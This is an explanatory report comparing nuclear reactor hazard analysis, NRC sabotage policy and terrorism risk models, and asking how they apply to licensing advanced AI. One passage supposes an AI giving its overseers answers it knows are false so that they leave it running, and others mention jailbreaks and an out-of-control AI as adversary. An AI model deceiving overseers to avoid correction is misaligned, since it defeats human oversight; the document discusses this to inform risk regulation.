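# Random failures, attackers and goal-directed AI in hazard analysis for licensing

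## How reactor licensing analyses failure, and how attacks differ

Hazard analysis is the part of a licence application that shows what can go wrong, how, and what prevents or limits it. In the United States, anyone who wants to build or run a civilian reactor must submit a hazard analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which grants a licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. Reactor hazard analysis methods were developed for equipment that fails by chance, such as a pump that does not start, a pipe that cracks, or a valve that sticks half open.

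*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts several of these methods to AI and sketches a scheme in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a fixed tolerance before they certify a system for deployment. The methods are difficult to apply to AI because much of the hazard comes from people who try to get round its safeguards, and some may come from systems that act on goals of their own, rather than from random failures such as a worn bearing.

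### Accidents the plant must survive

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to license reactors before anyone had much experience of running them. In a 1956 letter quoted in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (Nourbakhsh, 2025), the Commission told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably improbable, and containing the consequences if one happened anyway. Because nobody could yet calculate the probabilities, analysts made pessimistic assumptions so that any real accident would be milder than the one they had analysed. Engineers call this approach deterministic.

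Reactor licensing analysis centres on the design-basis accident, which the applicant must show the plant can withstand under prescribed conservative assumptions. In the classic case, the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks in two. Water that should cover the core pours out, and although the chain reaction has stopped, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel towards its melting point. The analyst also assumes a power cut and the failure of whichever pump, valve or generator matters most at that moment. Emergency cooling must still keep the core covered. The calculation does not take into account how often large pipes break. Regulators eventually prescribed more than a dozen accidents of this sort.

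The extra broken component in that analysis comes from the single-failure criterion, the rule that a safety function must still work when any one component in it fails. Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to do its safety job. If one occurrence knocks out several components, those losses count together as one failure. A system of pipes or circuits passes if it keeps its safety function after the loss of any one active component, such as a pump that has to start, while the passive parts work, and after the loss of any one passive component while the active parts work. Criterion 17 in the same appendix requires a plant's own power supplies, including batteries, to do their job even with a single failure. In practice, designers install two pumps where one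 would be enough, and they can check the result by counting, without knowing how often a pump fails.

Reactors have further layers of protection in case the emergency systems fail, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. If cooling fails, a thick containment building should hold the radioactive material, and if the building leaks, distance from towns should limit the harm. The early commissioners trusted these passive layers more than pumps, which an operator or automatic system has to switch on.

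The design-basis envelope is the set of events and conditions that the applicant must show the design withstands. It includes the prescribed accidents as well as earthquakes, floods, high winds, and the heat and radiation inside the plant. For each of these, the applicant needs a number to design to. The regulations call these numbers "reference bounds for design". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, explains the phrase to plant owners in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999). Regulators addressed events beyond the envelope later and piecemeal. For example, the NRC added rules for a total loss of alternating current after operating experience and risk studies showed that the original list had omitted something important.

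### From initiating event to core damage frequency

A plant can pass all of these tests without anyone knowing how likely a serious accident is. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, introduced the first method for estimating that likelihood. The method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines event frequencies and failure probabilities to estimate how often harm occurs.

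Suppose a small plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. This loss is the initiating event, and the analyst starts an event tree from it, which is a diagram that branches at each safety function the plant now needs. The branches show whether the reactor shuts down and whether backup cooling starts. Each path through the tree ends in a safe plant or a damaged core.

The analyst then needs the probability of the bad branch, and gets it from a fault tree, which runs backwards from "backup cooling fails" to the combinations of faults that would bring this about. The plant has two backup pumps and needs only one. Backup cooling therefore fails only if pump A *and* pump B fail. Pump A in turn fails if its motor burns out *or* its valve sticks *or* its power supply drops, and the analyst adds up those small chances to get a figure for the whole pump. Say it comes to one failure in 1,000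 demands, and the same for pump B. If the pumps fail independently, the sum is

0.01 per year × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001 per year,

or one core-damage accident in 100 million years from this path. A full study repeats the exercise for every initiating event and adds up all the paths that end in a damaged core. The total is the core damage frequency.

Most of the reassurance in that tiny number comes from multiplying the two pump figures together, which is legitimate only if a failure of pump A gives no information about pump B. At the other extreme, if pump B always failed whenever pump A did, one of the two factors would drop out and the answer would be one in 100,000 per year, a thousand times worse, with each pump exactly as reliable as before. (Engineers speak of common-cause failure when one shared cause disables several supposedly redundant components.)

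The field's history gives some reason to distrust estimates this low. In late 1971, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of major core damage at the same one in 100 million per reactor-year, which a later NRC report called highly optimistic. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of expert advisers, proposed a trial safety goal of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. According to the NRC history, the committee thought it would be very difficult to show with high confidence that a plant did much better, because of earthquakes, other events in which many things fail together, and sabotage. Reactor specialists had thus named deliberate attack as a limit on their own risk figures within five years of WASH-1400.

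Regulators still use the older approach alongside PRA. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found some mixture of fixed requirements and probability estimates in all five.

### What the 2026 overhaul would change

The NRC is now rewriting much of this framework. On 1 July 2026, in response to an executive order of May 2025, it proposed a rule titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The agency describes changes to Appendix A that would let applicants justify a departure from a design criterion within the application, where they now need a formal exemption. Applicants could also replace one prescribed accident, the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod, with another that suits their design. The agency also plans to revise Criterion 19, on control rooms, in connection with new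 fuels. The changes it describes do not include a new definition of single failure, so the single-failure criterion keeps its present meaning under the proposal. It may constrain applicants less, though, since they could presumably argue for a departure from a criterion such as 17 that includes the single-failure test. The NRC maintains that it would review such arguments as it does today.

Under the proposed rule, frequencies would count for more than they do now. The draft guidance that accompanies it sorts initiating events by how often they happen, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter on the proposal, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the cut-offs. An event that happens at least once in 10,000 reactor-years belongs to the design basis and gets the traditional pessimistic analysis. An event that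 happens between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years is beyond the design basis, so the applicant may assume realistic conditions and take credit for ordinary equipment that the event leaves intact. Anything rarer is treated as not credible, and the applicant can leave it out unless another regulation requires its consideration. The loss of cooling in the two-pump plant, at once in 100 years, would fall well within the design basis, because events are classified by the frequency of the initiating event alone, not of the whole chain that leads to a damaged core.

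The committee broadly supports the proposal and notes that applicants must still provide adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. The draft guidance treats compliance with the existing regulations as enough to ensure defence in depth. The committee agrees for large water-cooled reactors but doubts that this holds for new designs, because the special rules for events beyond the design basis came from operating experience with the old designs. This doubt is also relevant to any attempt to apply reactor rules to another technology.

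None of this is law yet. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that he wanted a final rule before the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October, the agency finished a much narrower rule on reusing test data from government reactor projects and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

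### What an attacker changes

An attacker at the two-pump plant does not have to wait a century for normal cooling to fail, because he can cut it off himself. He can choose a night when pump B is in pieces for maintenance, or he can disable both pumps, in which case their failures share a cause and are not independent. If he has the access and the tools, the chance of losing normal cooling and both pumps together is the chance that he carries out his plan. That might be one in two or one in ten, regardless of the one in 100 million calculated for random failures.

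Even an unfinished attack can make the calculated risk far too low. If an attacker secretly disables both pumps and does nothing else, the core is safe until normal cooling next fails by chance, which happens on average once in 100 years. Until someone notices, the frequency of core damage from this path is one in 100 per year instead of one in 100 million, a million times higher, but the pump reliability data in the PRA would not change. Routine pump tests limit how long this can last, provided that the attacker has not tampered with them.

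An analyst could try to repair the calculation by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds. With one attempt in 10,000 years and a one-in-ten chance of success, the frequency of successful attacks is one in 100,000 per year, a thousand times the figure for chance failures. But both inputs are made up, and better ones are hard to find. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the estimation of attack likelihood "controversial at best". It adds that analysts are still learning which cyberattacks to postulate in a plant with thousands of components, and which failure modes an attack could cause that nobody would expect at random. One such mode would be a control system that displays a stopped pump as running. Failing to think of such a mode is worse than giving it a doubtful probability,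 because the fault tree then leaves it out of the calculation entirely.

When the threat is an attacker, the inputs to the analysis also change with the defences. If the operator puts a guard on the pump room, the attacker may go for the power cables, or he may give up and choose another plant. A bearing's failure rate, by contrast, does not depend on what the operator has done to protect some other bearing. Adding a third independent pump of the same quality cuts the chance-failure figure a thousandfold, to one in 100 billion per year, but it gives the attacker only one more pump to disable, which is perhaps an hour's work.

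The deterministic tools are only partly effective against attackers. A plant that can survive a broken pipe can survive it whether the break was accidental or deliberate, and the design-basis accident remains useful when the frequency of the break is unknowable because it never depended on that frequency. But it can no longer be treated as a worst case, because an attacker could break the pipe and both pumps. The single-failure criterion has the same gap, since the two-pump plant meets it but an attacker can disable both pumps with two deliberate acts. Under the wording of the definition, one bomb that wrecks both pumps might still count as a single occurrence. Putting the pumps in separate rooms protects well against a bomb or a fire, but poorly against someone with the keys to both rooms. Each layer of defence in depth should delay an attacker, unless one stolen password opens several layers.

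The structure of a PRA model can also remain valid for attacks, even when its probabilities do not. The fault tree for the two-pump plant shows which combination of losses damages the core, and this remains true when somebody causes that combination on purpose. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* states that risk analyses help to show which systems need protection from cyberattack, even though methods that work well for safety do not automatically work well for security.

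American regulators mostly treat failures and attacks separately. The NRC has separate rules for sabotage and armed assault, based on the design-basis threat, which defines the attackers a licensee must be able to defend against. A rule the agency published in November 2026 also excludes threat assessment, physical security and mock-attack exercises from its Advisory Committee's safety reviews, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections.

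### Random, adversarial and strategic failure

The line between random failures and attacks is harder to draw for AI, and the analysis needs a third category. A random failure is one that nobody intended and whose frequency analysts can estimate from operating data or tests. For example, an AI system running part of a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it has no record that the line is due for maintenance. In an adversarial failure, a person chooses actions or inputs to defeat the safeguards, as when a hacker rewords a forbidden request until the model helps him break into a water utility. In a strategic failure, the AI system itself chooses actions that defeat the safeguards in pursuit of a goal. For example, a model could give its overseers answers that it has worked out are false, designed to pass their checks so that they leave it running.

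Google DeepMind made much the same division in 2025, sorting the risks of advanced AI by what drives them. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and mistakes happen because the world is complicated. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. DeepMind separated the groups because each needs different countermeasures. Ordinary safety engineering, meaning testing, verification and redundancy, should work about as well against an AI's mistakes as against a human's, and DeepMind concentrated its own strategy on misuse and misalignment, which involve an adversary.

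The reactor terms only loosely match AI mistakes and misalignment. A mistake is a random failure only if its rate holds steady, but an AI system may make the same mistake every time a certain situation comes up, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Misalignment is broader than strategic failure because it covers any action that the system knows its developer did not intend, even if no safeguard stood in the way.

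Some cases combine accident and attack. The weakness that a hacker exploits may have got into the model by accident, but the failure is adversarial because he searched for the input that triggers it. The category therefore depends on how the triggering conditions arise. A record of past failures is some guide to the future if those conditions arise by chance, but if a person or a system chooses them, the record mainly shows which conditions nobody has tried yet.

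A body that licensed advanced AI would have to decide which reactor analysis tools are still meaningful when failures are caused by an agent that can choose its actions. Specialists in reactor safety, nuclear security and terrorism risk have disagreed about versions of this question for decades. Some would leave attacks out of the risk figures, while others would model the attacker and quantify the risk. A regulator can also specify an attacker that every applicant must defend against, or require a single analysis that covers both accidents and attacks.

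## The case for keeping attacks out of risk figures

Some specialists hold that a risk figure should cover only what happens by chance, and that attacks should be analyzed separately, without estimating how often they occur. The NRC has taken this position on sabotage since its first large risk study, mainly because it had no data to estimate its frequency. Several terrorism analysts later reached a similar position because they think the probability of an attack can change once a defender acts on an estimate of it, so better data would not fully solve the problem.

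### Sabotage and the safety goals

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did not calculate the risk from sabotage. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The group thought the study had understated the uncertainty in its accident figures, but it called the omission of sabotage deliberate and proper, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

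The NRC did the same when it set numerical goals for reactor safety in 1986. Under these goals, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills a person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of death from all other accidents, and a similar limit applies to cancer. The NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of the goals because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". It wanted analysts to account for every other way a reactor accident could start, as fully as their methods allowed.

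In the same passage, the commissioners promise to keep the risks of sabotage and diversion "at their present very low level". This is hard to reconcile with the sentence before it, since an agency with no measure of a risk cannot know that the risk is very low. The commissioners may have meant that nobody had yet caused a radioactive release by sabotaging an American reactor, but that record is weak evidence about attackers who have not tried. In January 2001, less than eight months before the attacks of 11 September, the agency's top staff official sent the commissioners a revised policy that kept both sentences, in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001).

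### Terrorism in environmental reviews

Opponents of nuclear projects have sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to try to make the NRC analyse attacks. This law requires a federal agency to describe the significant environmental effects of a major decision, such as granting a licence, before making it. The lawsuits forced judges to consider whether an agency may leave out a risk because it cannot quantify it.

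In 1989 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a citizens' group's challenge to the licence for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to the summary in ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the court accepted the NRC's conclusion that existing techniques gave no meaningful basis for measuring the risk of sabotage. One judge dissented, arguing that the NRC could not ignore a risk merely because it was unquantifiable, and had not shown that there was no way to measure it. For severe accidents, however, the court held that the NRC should have considered design changes to make them less harmful, because the agency had never found that such accidents were too remote to matter.

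The NRC gave its fullest defence of the exclusion in 2002. A company called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep spent reactor fuel on a reservation in the Utah desert, and after 11 September the State of Utah asked for an analysis of a hijacked jumbo jet crashing into the site. Utah did not ask how likely this was. It wanted the agency to assume the attack and work out the consequences. The NRC's *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002) rejected the request on four grounds:

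- An attack by a third party is too distant from the act of licensing to count as one of its effects.
- Nobody can determine the likelihood of an attack on a particular facility, so the analysis would mean little.
- To assume that an attack happens is a "worst case" analysis, which the Supreme Court had said NEPA does not require. Anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another assumption.
- NEPA reviews are public, and a useful review would tell attackers where a facility is weak.

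The commissioners defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences and argued that they could not estimate the probability of terrorism. They contrasted it with earthquakes and hurricanes, which analysts can predict reasonably well from a region's geology and weather records. They also denied ignoring terrorism. Since the attacks, the agency had sent plant owners more than 30 updates to its threat advisories, ordered extra security at all 104 licensed power reactors, opened a new security office and begun research on aircraft crashes. It took these steps under its general duty to protect the public, which does not depend on NEPA.

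The reasoning is weaker where the commissioners discussed the Utah site. They maintained that even a qualitative assessment of the likelihood would be highly speculative, and then guessed that the probability was "minuscule". Their reasons were better airport security, strong storage casks, a remote location and far more inviting targets elsewhere. That guess is itself a qualitative assessment, and part of it depends on a judgement about what a terrorist would prefer to attack.

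Four years later, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected all four grounds in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a case about spent-fuel storage at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The judges said that an analyst can describe likely weapons, methods of attack, weak points and releases of radioactivity without knowing the numerical probability of any particular attack. They quoted a policy that the NRC itself had proposed in 1983, which recommended expert judgement, in numbers or in words, for sabotage and other causes of accidents on which there was little data. They also found it hard to see how the NRC could call attacks "remote and speculative" as a matter of law while conducting a top-to-bottom review of its security against the same threat. They thought that the agency, in its worst-case argument, had confused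 an analysis of a successful attack with an analysis of the worst attack imaginable.

Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Diablo Canyon, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice's brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, asked, among other things, whether the NRC must consider an attack "even if the risk is not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to hear the case in 2007, which left the question open. The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to that assessment and a demand for a closed hearing where opponents could see the secret security information behind it. The duty the Ninth Circuit had imposed in 2006 was therefore fairly light in practice.

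New Jersey argued that NEPA required an analysis of an airborne attack on the Oyster Creek plant before its licence could be renewed for another twenty years. The Third Circuit (2009) disagreed, which created a split with the Ninth Circuit, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out. The court's main reason was that renewal would be too remote a cause of the damage, since a terrorist would have to attack and the agencies responsible for stopping him would have to fail. This reasoning supports the NRC's first ground but does not depend on the claim that nobody can estimate the risk.

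The Ninth Circuit still applied the 2006 rule in 2016. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD*, it held that the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack on a site in downtown San Diego and had done so adequately. The rule may be less secure now, because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews.

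Under the Ninth Circuit's rulings, the NRC could still leave attacks out of its core damage frequency. The judges in the 2006 case doubted that the risk of attack was unquantifiable, but they required only a description of attacks and their consequences, without a frequency.

### When the attacker responds to the estimate

If the only problem were missing data, better intelligence might eventually solve it. The terrorism analysts' objection concerns a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security and others used to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect first:

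Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula treats an attack much as a PRA treats a loss of cooling, as an initiating event with its own frequency.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms, that its risk figures for separate targets cannot be added to give a total, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He also argued that a defender cannot use its scores to work out how best to spend a budget.

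Suppose that a defender has two targets, A and B. An attack on either succeeds half the time and costs 100 units when it does. Experts think that 80% of attacks will be on A and 20% on B. The expected loss per attack is then

(0.8 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.2 × 0.5 × 100) = 50.

The defender spends the whole budget on A and cuts its vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1. The formula now gives 8 for A and 10 for B, a total of 18, so the defender appears to have removed almost two-thirds of the risk. But an attacker who sees the new fences at A can go to B, where he still succeeds half the time and the expected loss is still 50. The total of 18 is correct for the old 80/20 split, which the spending has changed.

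Suppose the same budget could instead cut the vulnerability of both targets to 0.3. The formula ranks this plan below the concentrated one, although it does much better against an attacker who picks the weaker target.

| Defence plan | Expected loss by the formula (80/20 split) | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 50 | 50 |
| All protection at A | 18 | 50 |
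| Protection split between A and B | 30 | 30 |

Golany, Kaplan, Marmur and Rothblum reached a general version of this result in their 2009 paper *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not*. Against chance events, a defender should spend where each dollar reduces the expected loss most. Against someone who chooses targets, the defender should reduce the worst losses first, which usually means spreading the money more widely.

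The formula can still give good advice. If no attackers switch targets, protecting A alone is clearly the better plan. The two plans work equally well when three in eight of the attackers who would have chosen A go to B instead, which divides attacks equally between the two. A defender who knew that few attackers could switch, perhaps because they lived near A or hated what it stood for, could reasonably protect A. But that decision depends on information about the attackers' options, which the formula has no way to include.

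### What the attacker knows

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of attack probabilities. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that attacks are not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on his own knowledge and may also know what the analyst has concluded.

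They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work, so he chooses the third. The top two attacks now have no chance of happening, because the experts ranked them there. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

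A defender can avoid this by keeping the estimates secret, but attackers can still do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either attack, if it succeeds, kills a million people when there is no defense against it. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends defending only against that. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it will not and tries A instead. The expected toll is then 180,000 deaths if the defender protects only against B, and 144,000 if the defender protects against both. If the attacker could learn little from his research, the conventional advice is correct.

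An attack's chance of success also depends on its timing. If a plant is defenceless on three nights a year, an attack on a random night has less than a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who learns the maintenance schedule can wait for one of those nights. Brown and Cox conclude that an analyst cannot state the probability of success "given that an attack occurs" without knowing how patient the attacker is.

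Even a long record of attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invent one in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so that A looks like the obvious weakness. The attackers know that their elite members had made most of the type A attacks and that ordinary members had made nearly all the type B attacks:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
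|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

If the defender spends the budget on stopping type A, both groups shift towards type B, which succeeds about twice as often for each of them. Pump failure data can also mix good and bad pumps, but that mix does not change because an engineer has read the data.

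Ezell objected that these were toy examples and that nobody had shown the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is true, and the examples disprove the claim that attacks pose no special problem. But they do not show how often the formula misleads in practice, which would depend on how freely real attackers switch targets and how much they find out.

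Brown and Cox also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock as claiming that expert probabilities for political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses. The claim is probably too strong. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments found people who did much better than chance on such questions, although the questions were seldom about which building a hidden group would attack. Brown and Cox's reply also gives a more specific warning about computer models of political crises. A model that predicts each country's conflict will continue as before can score well on accuracy, yet it will miss every new outbreak. A model of attacks on reactors could fail in the same way, because a prediction of no attack would be right on almost every day.

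Both authors still want defenders to do analysis. They recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They would also shift effort from guessing where attacks will come to finding out which investments help a system keep working after one. Cox's 2008 paper favours models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence, a position close to that of analysts who want to model attackers quantitatively.

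### Three reports from the National Research Council

The National Research Council, which carried out studies for the US government, considered these arguments in three reports. Its 2008 report on bioterrorism examined a Homeland Security risk assessment that treated terrorists' choices as branches of an event tree, with probabilities supplied by experts. The committee recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. It wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American defences and pursue their own objectives. The committee did not object to modelling attackers, and many of its proposals required more of it.

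The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical of the formula. It called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts, which is a weaker claim than saying that analysts should multiply the three together. It found some of the department's tools adequate in principle if applied well, but considered none of the methods, except those for natural disasters, good enough yet to support decisions. It also cited Cox's work on pitfalls that can invalidate results, and urged the department to hire its own risk specialists rather than let contractors direct the work.

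The 2011 report on security at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites comes closest to the NRC's position. The department had asked whether risk methods could help it balance security against cost. The committee answered that more quantitative or more precise risk assessment was not the solution, because analysts had no comprehensive basis for listing the strategies a creative adversary might use, let alone assigning them probabilities. It did think the structured reasoning of a PRA could help people understand how a site might fail.

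All three committees rejected treating an attacker's choice as a random event with a fixed probability, but only the 2011 committee would keep attack probabilities out of the analysis altogether.

### Language models

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) apply the argument to systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A PRA requires an analyst to list the possible harmful events and estimate how often each happens. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for language models because the systems are so new and complex, and especially impractical when an adversary adapts to the defences.

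They propose a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, and concentrate on those that a designer can use without estimating probabilities. The catalogue has five overlapping groups, which they illustrate as follows:

- Structural strategies make a system tolerate surprises. A developer might pass a model's inputs and outputs through several different kinds of filter, or have the system hand over to a human when something looks wrong.
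- Reactive strategies detect trouble early and contain it.
- Formal strategies are systematic procedures for finding hazards, such as working through a list of failure modes and asking what each would do to the system. Event trees and fault trees remain useful here without their numbers.
- Counter-adversarial strategies include decoys, randomised defences and reducing the number of places that an attacker can reach.
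- Multi-stage strategies spread decisions over time, for example by releasing a series of prototypes under control.

A designer narrows the list by asking how much damage a failure could do, what resources the project has, and whether the project faces adversaries. Gutfraind and Bier count an out-of-control AI among the possible adversaries, and expect that designers will need to defend against the model itself as models become more capable.

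There is little evidence that the catalogue helps. In an earlier study, Gutfraind and a co-author reviewed it for one deployed system that sometimes made up facts. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or adopted another 31%. The study did not test security against attackers. Overlapping protections can also introduce failures of their own. Gutfraind and Bier note that this happened at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979.

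Gutfraind and Bier expect risk managers to rely more on probabilities as data accumulate. This is reasonable for a model's ordinary mistakes but less clearly right for attacks, because a year of data on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block) describes that year's attackers and defences. A licensing body would also have difficulty using the catalogue, which can help a designer find protections but contains no test of whether an applicant has done enough.

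### Does an omitted risk count as zero?

Critics of the exclusion argue that people treat a risk left out of the total as if it did not exist. The owner of the two-pump plant, for example, could buy a third pump, which cuts the calculated frequency of core damage a thousandfold, or put separate locks and keys on the two existing pump rooms, which does not change the figure. An owner who ranks improvements by their effect on the figure will buy the pump, even if a thief with a master key is a more likely cause of an accident.

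The Private Fuel Storage case gives this objection some support. Utah first argued that the company's safety analysis was deficient because it omitted a suicide attack by air. The licensing board refused to hear the argument because the NRC had considered requiring protection against aircraft used as weapons when it wrote its security rules for such sites in 1998, and had decided against it. When Utah turned to environmental law, the NRC replied that nobody could quantify the risk. Neither route therefore obliged anyone to analyse such an attack on the site before it received a licence. In this licensing case, the practical effect was much the same as assuming a probability of zero, although the agency had not literally done so.

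The NRC's conduct elsewhere counts against the objection. It issued new security orders without estimating the probability of an attack, and every operating plant had complied by the end of August 2002. Critics still thought the agency was too slow. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* complained that the top-to-bottom review had no timetable or specific goals and had become a "graveyard" for hard policy questions. The objection also applies to including attacks, because a number can create false comfort too. The defender of targets A and B included attacks in the calculation and would have reported a fall from 50 to 18 when nothing had improved.

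On balance, leaving attacks out of a risk figure seems defensible where a separate rule requires somebody to deal with them, but hard to defend otherwise. For reactors, that rule is the design-basis threat, which applies however unlikely an attack may be. Such a rule would matter more for advanced AI, because a reactor's accident figure still covers a large part of the danger without sabotage. An AI developer who left out everything that depends on a person's or a system's choices would be counting only mistakes, and could report a very low risk for a model that helps anybody who rewords a forbidden request.

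## The case for modelling attackers quantitatively

A plant owner defending two pumps against saboteurs must decide how many guards to hire and where to post them, and the regulator must decide whether that is enough. Many risk analysts think quantitative models can improve both decisions, even though no record shows how often attacks will happen. Some treat an attack as one more uncertain event in an ordinary PRA. Others predict the attacker's actions from his goals and knowledge, so the prediction changes when the defences change.

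### Attackers in an event tree

John Garrick, who had helped to develop PRA for nuclear plants, proposed with colleagues in 2004 to extend it to terrorism. Ezell and colleagues defended event trees for the same purpose in 2010. The approach is easiest to defend when the analyst splits an attack into steps. At the two-pump plant, somebody has to decide to attack, get through the fence, reach the pump rooms, and disable both pumps and the normal cooling before the guards stop him. Only the first step requires a guess about an attacker's intentions. For the rest, the owner can time how long cutting the fence takes, test the alarms, and stage mock attacks to see how often the guards arrive in time. The estimate for the first step is the weak point, because terrorists can observe a country's vulnerabilities, as Parnell, Smith and Moxley noted in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009).

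Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared event trees, decision trees, Bayesian networks, game theory and several other methods on the same problem, the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. Some of these methods treat the attacker's choice as an uncertainty for the defender, and others model it as a decision the attacker makes. Merrick and Parnell found that the attacker's choices are hard to estimate directly, especially because the attacker adapts to what the defender does. Modelling the attacker's decision breaks that judgement into smaller ones and shows how the risk shifts as the attacker adapts.

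### One guard and two targets

A small game shows how a model can produce attack probabilities. A defender has one guard and two targets. She loses 100 if the attacker strikes target A and 40 if he strikes target B, but nothing if the target he strikes is guarded. He strikes once, without knowing where the guard is that night.

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 40 |
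| Guard at B | 100 | 0 |

The obvious plan is to guard A every night. An attacker who works this out goes to B, and the defender loses 40. She can do better by choosing at random each night. If she guards A with probability *p*, an attack on A costs her 100 × (1 − *p*) on average and an attack on B costs her 40 × *p*. A higher *p* makes A safer and B more exposed, so the larger of the two losses is as small as possible when they are equal:

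100 × (1 − *p*) = 40 × *p*, which gives *p* = 100/140 = 5/7.

With the guard at A five-sevenths of the time, the expected loss is about 28.6 wherever the attacker goes.

The same reasoning gives the attacker's best plan. If he strikes A with probability *q*, the defender loses 40 × (1 − *q*) on average by guarding A and 100 × *q* by guarding B. He does best when these losses are equal, so that she cannot gain by favouring either target, which happens when *q* is 2/7. He therefore strikes B, the less valuable target, most of the time, because the guard is usually at A. In an event tree, an expert would have to supply these probabilities and might well assume that the more valuable target was more likely to be struck. Here the analyst calculates them from the losses, and can recalculate them if the losses or the number of guards change.

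So far the game predicts how attacks divide between the targets but not how many there are. If the analyst gives the attacker the option of not attacking, it can also predict whether he tries at all. Suppose that his gain equals the defender's loss, and that an attempt costs him 30 in equipment and risk of prison. Against the random guard he can expect to gain only 28.6, so he does not attack. He would attack if an attempt cost him 20.

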